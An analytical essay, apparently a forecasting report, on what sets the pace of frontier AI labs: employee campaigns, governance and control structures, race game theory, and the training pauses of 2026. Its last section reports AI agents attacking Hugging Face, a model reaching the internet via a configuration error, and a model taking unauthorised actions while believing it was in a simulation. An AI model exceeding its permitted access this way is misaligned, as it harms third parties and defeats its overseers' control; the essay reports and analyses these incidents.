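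At a lab whose chief executive warns about catastrophe, an engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated may also hide that view. So we can't assume that more employees want restraint than say they do.

### Google's military contracts

The best-known staff victory at an AI company concerned how AI was used. In 2017, Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In spring 2018, about 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned.

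Managers had defended the contract, but in June they told staff that Google wouldn't renew it when it expired the next year. Pichai also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Staff didn't get everything they wanted, since Google said it would continue to work with the armed forces in other ways. Later that year, about 1,400 employees protested against a censored search engine for China, which Google eventually abandoned.

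The weapons pledge that staff had won lasted almost seven years, until Google removed it in February 2025 after it lost support among the company's leaders. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had once been among the leaders most wary of military work, and DeepMind's founders had reportedly asked for limits on it when they sold the company to Google in 2014. But Hassabis helped to announce the pledge's removal, arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

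Google's leaders had also become more willing to refuse staff demands. In 2024, almost 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of the staff, asked for an end to military contracts, and Google didn't agree. About the same share had objected to Maven, so a forecast based on that case would have been wrong. In April 2024, Google also fired around 50 workers after protests against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

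Project Maven continued after Google withdrew. Other companies took over, and by 2026 the project was using Anthropic's model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. The campaign had much less effect on what the Pentagon could do than on what Google did.

### Five days at OpenAI

The strongest staff campaign restored Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. The board had dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Three days later, employees published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. Over 700 of about 770 employees signed it. The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered jobs to all OpenAI employees.

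The staff won their main demand when Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and he still ran the company in 2026. They did not get everything they asked for, because one of the directors who had removed him kept his seat.

It is doubtful that the employees signed because of their views on the pace of AI. The board hadn't given pace as its reason for firing Altman, and the staff had several motives, including loyalty and fear that the company would collapse. They also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might have fallen through without Altman. Some later told reporters that they felt pressured to sign. A 90% signature rate can therefore overstate agreement, just as a 2% rate can understate it.

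The leadership was split, too. Most senior executives backed Altman, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter after voting as a director to dismiss Altman. Staff opinion predicted the outcome better than the board's position did, although the board had formal authority over the decision. But the views of the executives and Microsoft pointed to the same outcome.

### Speaking out, and the Pentagon again

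In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter that claimed a "right to warn" about AI risks. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism, set up anonymous channels for concerns, and promise not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed. Five of the signers still worked at the two companies, far below 1% of the staff, and the four at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

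The letter had some success. Labs later adopted whistleblower policies, and California's SB 53 made some protections compulsory. But the letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the scandal over OpenAI's exit contracts, which embarrassed the company a few weeks earlier and helped prompt the letter. OpenAI had already backed down on those contracts before the letter appeared.

The next large campaign was again about military uses. In February 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Amodei refused, even though Anthropic could lose a $200 million contract. More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees soon signed a letter urging their own leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" with Anthropic, according to The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*. That was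 about 1% of the two workforces, based on Trask's later headcounts.

The signers had understood that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that another would give in. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon later that month. Euronews (2026) described it as allowing "unfettered use" of OpenAI's technology in military operations, and the Center for AI Safety wrote that it permitted autonomous kill chains, in which AI can select and attack targets. Altman disputed such descriptions, saying the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

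Even by Altman's account, OpenAI hadn't stood with Anthropic, so the letter failed to win its main demand at OpenAI. Google already had a Pentagon contract, and the letter didn't lead it to announce a joint refusal. Whether Google also gave up specific limits depends on contract terms, so that part is best coded as unresolved. Anthropic refused, but its chief executive had already wanted to, so its refusal is poor evidence of staff influence.

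### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had signed the July letter, resigned publicly, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". One of his colleagues wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Coxon seems to have made public a view that many of his colleagues already held, rather than changed many minds at Anthropic, as Kuran's model would lead us to expect.

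Other employees followed. Evan Hubinger, who tests safety methods at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Julie Steele of OpenAI said companies needed to slow down. Six people told the newspaper that some employees had urged executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Nobody knows what share of the staff those employees represented. A new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, set out to help workers hold their employers to safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the group, encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their positions.

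The leaders responded quickly, at least in words. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry had to improve its models more slowly, and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis expressed support.

But the executives had been moving in this direction before Coxon resigned. Amodei had signed the July letter, and Pachocki had written that no lab had solved the problem of controlling AI well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The statements also fell short of the pause some staff had asked for, since Altman offered one only if his rivals joined. Fortune suggested that the July letter contributed to training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the security incidents are an obvious alternative explanation.

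Staff worry had been a poor predictor before that summer. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found serious concern among lab workers, and the labs went on to train far more capable models. Qureshi recounts that a writer who conducted long off-the-record interviews with lab researchers also found people who acknowledged the risks and kept building. A steady level of worry among staff, like the public's steady majority, can't explain why a lab pauses in one month and not in another.

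Staff also influence companies outside public campaigns. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal Slack messages rather than an open letter. A study that recorded only petitions and resignations would miss cases like that one, as well as private requests that executives ignored.

### Where staff get their leverage

Employees have no formal authority over a training run, but they can make some decisions expensive. A company that cares only about cost should give way when

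p × L > C

where p is the chance that staff carry out their threat, L is what the company would lose if they did, and C is the cost of doing what they ask. In November 2023, p was high because Microsoft had offered everyone a job, and L was almost the whole company. For Maven, C was small. Google's cloud chief reportedly told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, at a time when Google's parent company earned over $110 billion a year. Leaked emails suggested that executives hoped for much more business later, so C was larger than that, though still modest.

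A general pause would cost far more. A lab that stopped training for six months could lose customers and investors to rivals, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public within a year. Employees' threats also have to be believable. Employees lose little by signing an open letter, and some joked in September that they had lost count of how many they had signed. They risk more by threatening to resign before a share sale, which should worry executives more but also makes fewer employees likely to do it.

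Scarce skills give lab employees leverage. A few hundred people may know how to run the largest training jobs and which approaches have already failed, and a company can't replace them quickly. That leverage may not last. Anthropic said in June that AI already wrote most of the code added to the company's software, and a professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected recursive self-improvement to leave companies needing fewer researchers. If that happens, staff will lose influence over the pace of AI as the automation they fear takes hold.

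Resignation works better for changing how a company behaves than for slowing an industry. If a worried engineer moves to another lab, her new employer speeds up. If she leaves AI altogether, her old employer hires someone less worried, and the remaining staff become a little more comfortable with the current pace. This gives people like Mishkin one reason to care about the influence they have by staying.

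### A pledge to stop together

Staff would have to coordinate across rival labs to affect the pace of the whole field. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge. Each researcher would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab made the same promise. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The organisers would publish the number of pledges at each lab, without naming the lab, and would reveal the signers' names only if the condition was met.

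A pledge like this would reduce the risk of being first, since nobody has to stop until enough others have promised to. It would also produce better evidence than a petition, because signers would be risking their jobs. But whether the condition is met depends on the least willing lab. If everyone on the first list of the Pacing the Frontier letter took the pledge, which is very optimistic, and N were 100, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would pass easily, but Meta, with 62 signatures, would not. The proposal's first list of labs also includes xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the condition would probably not be met even with a much lower N.

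Leaving out the reluctant labs would make the condition easier to meet but the stoppage less useful. One reader replied that labs such as Meta and xAI were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff as well. The organisers would also have to verify, without alerting the employer, that each signer worked at a lab, and according to the proposal there is probably no risk-free way to do this. Some signers might back out once the condition was met, although they would be embarrassed to do so after their names were published.

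Two people told the New York Times that the labs feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down. An agreement among employees would avoid some of that risk, but American labour law protects strikes over pay and working conditions more clearly than strikes over what a company builds.

### Uses, pace and agreement at the top

The campaigns differ in almost every way that might matter:

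| Campaign | Main demand | Share of staff | Leaders beforehand | Outcome | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven (2018) | Stop work on weapons | About 5% | For the contract, with some doubters | Contract not renewed, weapons pledge adopted | The pledge lasted until 2025 |
| OpenAI letter (2023) | Reinstate Altman | Over 90% | Board against, most executives for | Altman returned | Yes |
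| Right to Warn (2024) | Protect critics | Under 1% | OpenAI had begun to back down | Partial success | Mostly |
| DeepMind letter (2024) | End military contracts | About 5% | Against | Refused | No change to last |
| Military AI letter (2026) | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | About 1% at first | Willing to work with the Pentagon | OpenAI made a deal, Google unclear | No change to last |
| Pacing the Frontier (2026) | Government tools for a slowdown | 2% to 10% at three companies | Many in favour | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Too early to say |
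| Requests for a pause (September 2026) | Pause until there are safeguards | Unknown | Open to slowing together | Leaders backed a joint slowdown | Too early to say |

These cases don't show that staff have more influence over how AI is used than over how fast it is developed. Staff won two of five disputes about uses, counting the Chinese search engine and the Israeli contract. Staff have clearly asked their own companies to slow development only once, and the outcome had too many other causes to count as a win or a loss. Both wins on uses came from protests at Google in 2018, so they may have had more to do with Google at that time than with the kind of demand.

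Employees will probably find it harder to change the pace of AI development than to stop a particular use of it. A company can give up one contract and keep growing, while a pause affects everything it sells. It is also easier to organise colleagues against a weapon that nearly all of them reject than for a slowdown whose length and conditions they dispute. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 researchers, found overwhelming opposition to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but less opposition to other military work, particularly logistics.

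The size of a campaign doesn't explain the results well, since 5% participation was enough for Google's staff in 2018 but not in 2024. Whether at least some leaders agreed with the staff fits the results better. Staff had powerful allies in November 2023 and some sympathisers at the top of Google in 2018, while the campaigns that failed outright faced leaders who wanted the contracts. But a large company nearly always has one executive who sympathises with a protest, and that person is easy to find after the staff have won. To test the pattern fairly, a researcher would have to record leaders' positions before each outcome was known.

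If the pattern holds, staff opinion is most useful to a forecaster when a lab's leaders disagree among themselves. Its effect would be hard to detect at Anthropic, because Amodei signed the same letter as his employees, but easier to detect at Meta. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

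## How far do a few owners, directors and executives set a lab's direction?

When Mark Zuckerberg rejected his rivals' talk of doom in July 2026, Meta's other shareholders could not outvote him. According to Meta's 2025 filings, he owned about 13% of the company but held about 61% of the votes. A handful of people also have the final say at the other leading labs, though they get it in different ways.

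### How a small stake becomes a majority of votes

In a company with dual-class shares, some shares carry more votes than others, and founders usually keep the shares with more votes. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder holds 120 that carry ten votes each, and the public holds 880 that carry one vote each. The founder owns 12% of the company but casts 1,200 of the 2,080 votes, or 58%. At this ten-to-one ratio, a founder needs just over 9% of the shares for a majority of the votes.

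The founder can lose that majority when the company raises money. If it sells 500 new shares with one vote each, the founder's share of the votes falls to 47%. If the new shares have no votes, the founder keeps 58% of the votes, even though the founder's stake in the company shrinks to 8%. Meta's plan to sell up to $60 billion of non-voting shares would therefore pay for computing power without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

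Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes between them, so they control the company only when they agree. Neither is its chief executive. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and Elon Musk runs both. Before SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, Musk reportedly had about 42% of its equity and 79% of its votes. The sale concentrated power with him, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

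### Who can stop a run or a release?

Shareholders elect directors but don't vote on training runs. The directors appoint a chief executive, who decides with other managers what to train and release. People who control the board can still stop a run by replacing the managers or threatening to.

| Company | Who decides day to day | Who chooses the directors | Safety check outside management |
|---|---|---|---|
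| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | None comparable |
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai, with Demis Hassabis at DeepMind | Page and Brin, if they agree | None comparable |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Musk | None comparable |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation | A foundation committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A trust for four seats, the founders for three | The trust can replace most of the board |

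OpenAI has the clearest written power to halt a release. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns only 26% of the company, but it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal group advises and Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's risk thresholds.

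The committee's power over training is less clear. It reviews safety practices in "model development and deployment" and has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Whether it could stop a training run depends on how broadly OpenAI interprets those words, and the company hasn't published its interpretation, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring.

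The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model release be delayed, and that nobody had pushed back. He said its requests for more information had delayed other releases. No poll or staff letter would have revealed this restraint, although the public doesn't know which models were involved or why the committee acted.

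Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can oversee OpenAI closely. The committee's members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Kolter serves on the foundation's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

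OpenAI's history is another reason not to judge who controls a lab by formal powers alone. Its board had the authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but reversed the decision within days under pressure from staff and investors.

### Anthropic after its flotation

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as experts with no financial interest in the company's success. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including electing the other three directors.

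The founders' majority doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Amodei has about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion shares, based on the shareholdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, that is about 13% of the shares outstanding, or 9% counting options and other shares not yet issued. Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so four of them, with about 7% of the company, can decide a shareholder vote.

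The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a training run against his wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace them with people who agreed. Those directors could then order a halt or appoint a new chief executive, but the process could take longer than the run.

The trust didn't have a working majority on the board shortly before the flotation. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had wanted to stop a run and the other three hadn't.

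The founders may also be able to defeat the trust. Before the flotation, a supermajority of investors could terminate it, a weakness that Fortune (2026) called Anthropic's "kill switch". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the new structure lets the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees vote on this and a few other matters through a special class of shares, and their votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic's staff therefore have a little formal authority, but they could use it to weaken the trust's check on the company as well as to support it.

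Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Unless the board steps in, Amodei and his managers make that decision.

### Do leaders do what they say?

The record since 2023 doesn't show that the opinions owners, directors and executives state in public are the best guide to what their lab will do, even if a few of them can stop it.

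In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, but Meta's leaders didn't. Over the next three years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all trained far more capable models, so knowing who had signed would not have helped a forecaster predict whether a lab would hold back.

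The statement contained no request to slow down, so the signers didn't necessarily break their word. Perhaps they would have moved even faster without these worries, but that is hard to check because nobody outside the labs has a dated plan from 2023 to compare with what the signers did.

Musk's case is harder to excuse. In March 2023, he signed an open letter that asked all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Less than four months later, he announced his own AI lab, xAI. The other labs hadn't paused, and he may have thought that staying out would achieve nothing.

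Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for the models it was building. In February 2026, it replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

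Amodei's warnings about AI would have led a forecaster to expect Anthropic to keep its pledge. But Anthropic had also long argued that careful developers should be among the leaders in AI, and a forecaster who gave that argument more weight would have been less surprised when it didn't. Executives hold several views at once, so it is easy to find one afterwards that fits the decision. A fair test needs a rule chosen in advance. One such rule is that when an executive's stated aims conflict, the lab will do whatever keeps it competitive. That rule would have been right about Musk and about Anthropic's pledge, but wrong about the two releases that OpenAI's committee delayed.

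Anthropic could drop its pledge because the people who made it could also change it. OpenAI would find it harder to remove its committee's power to halt releases, since its foundation must notify California's attorney general before making any material change. But an expert quoted by Fortune in June said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement because its structure made it harder to sell shares at a good price.

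Leaders' positions on laws can change quickly too. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, it said the law should go further (Fortune, 2026). One expert thought stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

After Anthropic's flotation in November, Amodei made a promise that forecasters can test in future. He said the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow the frontier on its own, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it can't get AI to help build better AI. Shareholders can sue over a misleading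 prospectus, so the executives had good reason to word it carefully. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic expects its safety work to keep up, but the company will have to choose between them if that work falls behind.

Leaders' general statements have been no better a guide to what labs will do than public opinion. In 2023, most American voters wanted AI to slow down and several chief executives warned of extinction, but a forecaster who took either as a sign of coming restraint would have been wrong. Leaders' spending plans have been more useful, because a company that has just committed billions of dollars to computing power probably intends to use it.

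### The race as a game

Many people at the labs explain the gap between words and actions by saying competition has put them in a prisoner's dilemma, in which no lab can slow down alone without falling behind.

Suppose two labs compete for a market worth 100. If they go at the same speed, each gets half. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing also raises the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The chance is 10% if both go slowly, 30% if one races and 40% if both do. If both slow down, each can expect 90% of 50, which is 45. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

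| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 14, B gets 56 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 56, B gets 14 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (56 against 45) or races (30 against 14). The same is true for B, so both race and get 30, although both would prefer the 45 they would get if both slowed down. If this picture is accurate, a lab's decision to race doesn't show that its leaders want a race. Replacing them also wouldn't help much, because their successors would face the same payoffs.

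But these payoffs only count what happens to the company. A disaster on the scale the 2023 statement described would also harm everyone else. Let D be how much a lab's leader cares about that harm, measured in the same units as the market. The leader then has to subtract D times the chance of disaster from each payoff:

If B slows down: slowing gives 45 − 0.1D, racing gives 56 − 0.3D

If B races: slowing gives 14 − 0.3D, racing gives 30 − 0.4D

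If D is below 55, both labs still race. Between 55 and 160, each lab would rather slow down as long as the other does, so they mainly need a way to trust each other. Above 160, which is only 1.6 times the value of the market, a lab does better to slow down even if its rival races. People who believe that AI could kill everyone ought to put D far above 160, which would mean they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma.

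A leader can answer that the example overstates what one lab can achieve. It assumes that if A slows down alone, the chance of disaster falls from 40% to 30%. If B would hire A's researchers and build the same systems just as fast, the chance might stay at 40%. Slowing down would then cost A money without making anyone safer, and A should race however large D is. Some people at the labs go further and think the danger is lower when a careful company is in front. Much of the disagreement between the labs and their critics is therefore a factual one about how much safer the world becomes when one leading lab slows down. There is little direct evidence, because no leading lab has stopped for long.

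Under the memorandum with California, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, which is for advanced AI to benefit all of humanity, when they decide on safety and security. They can't argue that OpenAI must keep pace with rivals to protect shareholders' money, but they could still argue that the mission suffers if a less careful rival wins.

The example also treats the race as a single choice, but labs make new decisions every few months. Suppose each lab promises to go slowly until the other races, and then to race forever. A lab that breaks the promise gains 11 once (56 instead of 45) but loses 15 in every later round (30 instead of 45). It would keep the promise if it gave each round at least 42% as much weight as the round before. This works only if the labs can see each other's training runs and neither expects to win the race outright in the next round. If AI systems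 soon speed up their own development, as Anthropic hopes, a lab might decide that one secret round of racing would be enough to win.

### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky's reply to the July letter is right about the chief executives' authority. Amodei could halt a training run tomorrow, and Anthropic's public shareholders couldn't vote to restart it.

A pause wouldn't necessarily ruin Anthropic, either. On 30 September, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It owed $69.8 billion over the next year under its contracts for computing power and other purchases. It could have covered those payments nearly twice without the money from its flotation, and it could have kept selling its existing models during a pause.

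A long pause would be much harder. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can pay only if sales grow a great deal, and during a long pause customers might leave for better models elsewhere. Amodei chose these commitments, so he can't treat them as an outside force, but they do make Sinofsky's advice harder to follow now.

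OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 without waiting for its rivals, so the claim that no lab will slow down alone is also too strong. Competition better explains why labs don't stop for a year than why they don't stop for two weeks.

If leaders want the joint slowdown they say they would accept, they should support rules that bind every lab equally, because such rules remove the disadvantage of going first. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have applied to all large developers doing business in California. They may have thought the bill was badly written, and it wouldn't have stopped developers elsewhere. Still, their opposition counts against the idea that only competition kept them from slowing down. OpenAI's later request for a stronger SB 53 fits that idea better, although a law that mostly requires transparency would do little to slow anyone.

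### Investors, antitrust law and China

Investors can't outvote the founders at Meta or Anthropic, but they can refuse to buy more shares, and every lab needs money for computing power. NDTV Profit noted that Anthropic warned its investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for its mission. They bought the shares anyway, and the price rose by more than a third on the first day. They may have accepted the risk of a costly pause, or not believed one was likely.

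Some investors have more influence over a lab because they also supply it. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, partly in non-voting shares. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic must spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses them. A training pause wouldn't reduce those bills. Google competes with Anthropic but also gains when Anthropic does well.

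Antitrust law makes it risky for AI labs to slow down together. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. Courts could see a promise among labs to delay their next models as one. Good intentions may not be enough of a defence. In 1978, a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

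The labs can lawfully lobby together for a law that slows everyone down, and they can ask the Justice Department for its view of an agreement before they sign it. Antitrust law also doesn't stop any company from slowing down by itself. It therefore helps explain why Altman and Amodei haven't signed a pact, but not why each kept training while calling for a slower pace.

Chinese developers could still continue if every American lab agreed to stop. How much this matters depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are. If the American labs were a year ahead, they could spend six months on safety and still be in front, but with a two-month lead they would have little time for it. The closest rivals are often American, though, so a lab that paused alone might be overtaken by Meta or xAI first.

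Labs also have a motive to exaggerate the Chinese threat, because it helps them argue for fewer rules and more data centres. China's government doesn't always put speed first, as its limits on buying Nvidia chips showed, so an agreement with it might be less hopeless than people who make the race argument assume. But the labs would need the US government to negotiate one, and Trump has opposed slowing down.

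### Different owners, same direction

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta almost by himself, Dario Amodei shares power at Anthropic with six co-founders and a trust, and OpenAI answers to a nonprofit. Yet all three companies trained much more capable models and bought much more computing power between 2023 and 2026. Because they are controlled so differently, something they have in common must explain most of that growth. Competition for customers, money and researchers is the obvious candidate. Another is their leaders' shared belief that powerful AI is worth building, and there isn't enough evidence so far to separate the effects of the two.

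Control matters more for particular decisions. OpenAI might have released two models sooner without a committee that had the right to object. Meta could stop within a day if Zuckerberg became convinced that the next model was too dangerous to train, but his directors would have little hope of making him stop if he weren't convinced. A forecaster who knows who can stop a training run still needs to know what those people would lose by stopping that month, and whether something has happened to make continuing look worse.

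## What caused the training pauses of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed parts of their AI training several times between July and November 2026. National opinion hardly changed in those months and was the same for every American lab, so the pauses are the closest thing to a test of why labs hold back. However, several of the pauses followed the same incidents, so there are only three or four separate cases.

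### What stopped, and when

The companies stopped two kinds of training. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a model learns from a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards whatever succeeds. These tasks often let the model run code or use other tools, so a badly isolated task can let it reach real computer systems.

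| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) attack Hugging Face during an internal test |
| Late July to mid-August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 people, nearly all lab employees, publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on its next model, Astra |
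| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week pause and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses a pause of several weeks |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower progress |
| 20 September | An OpenAI model gets onto the internet without permission, and OpenAI pauses training again |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
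| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus mentions a delay to its next model |
| 30 November | Amodei announces that delay publicly |

OpenAI wrote in September that the two-week pause had covered "certain frontier training", including some for Astra. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's pause covered unreleased models. Anthropic's own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described it more narrowly as a pause of higher-risk reinforcement learning environments.

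Sources disagree on the date of the September incident, but it was probably 20 September. The Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report gives that date. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause also began on 20 September. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dated the incident to 2 September. If that were correct, OpenAI would have kept training for 18 days and paused only after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's essay, which would make outside pressure a much better explanation for the pause.

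OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to offer the model to the public in October, but in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was allowed to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

### What each explanation predicts

A lab's leaders make the decision to pause, so the explanations differ in what they think the leaders were responding to.

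| Explanation | When restraint should begin | Which labs should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Soon after a break-in or an alarming test result | Labs that had one |
| Staff pressure | After letters, resignations or private demands | Labs whose staff pushed hardest |
| Public and political pressure | After opinion shifts, or as elections and new laws approach | All American labs at about the same time |
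| Leaders' own judgement | When leaders change their minds, with or without an incident | Labs with the most worried leaders |
| Leaders' commercial interest | When a pause costs little or helps to sell something | Labs that gain most from looking careful |

### The incidents

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be able to cause severe harm through hacking. The company's internal rules required stronger safeguards before it could continue developing a model that dangerous, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

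OpenAI's stated reason may not be its real one, but what the company chose to stop also fits that reason. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet. The company then checked each type of work before letting it restart, and gave priority to safety research. A company that mainly wanted to calm the public might have stopped something more visible, such as sales of its existing models.

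The Astra decision of 7 August followed a test rather than a break-in. OpenAI concluded from its evaluations that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*. Someone who knew the company's written rule and the test results could have predicted the decision without knowing anyone's opinion on the pace of AI, but few people outside OpenAI could have done so.

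The September pause is the clearest case. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training after 11 days. Neither staff nor voters had become happier with the pace of AI development in that time, so their opinion was probably not the main reason for the pause.

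Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents. Nolan reported that the company attributed the pause to two that came to light in late July, including one in which its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Anthropic said the model had convinced itself that it was in a simulation, even after it encountered evidence that it was on the real internet.

But most incidents didn't lead to a pause, so an incident alone was a poor predictor of one. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents but had announced only a few pauses. The July attack was unusually serious, and OpenAI couldn't have dealt with it quietly, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. It is therefore unclear how much OpenAI was responding to the danger and how much to the embarrassment.

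### The staff letter

Some people in the industry credited the employees. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked on X whether the pauses were a "success story" for the July letter. In the same post, which Nolan quoted, Roon hoped that labs would act before any "loss of control events" next time. Roon admired the letter but seems to have thought that the incidents also contributed to the pauses.

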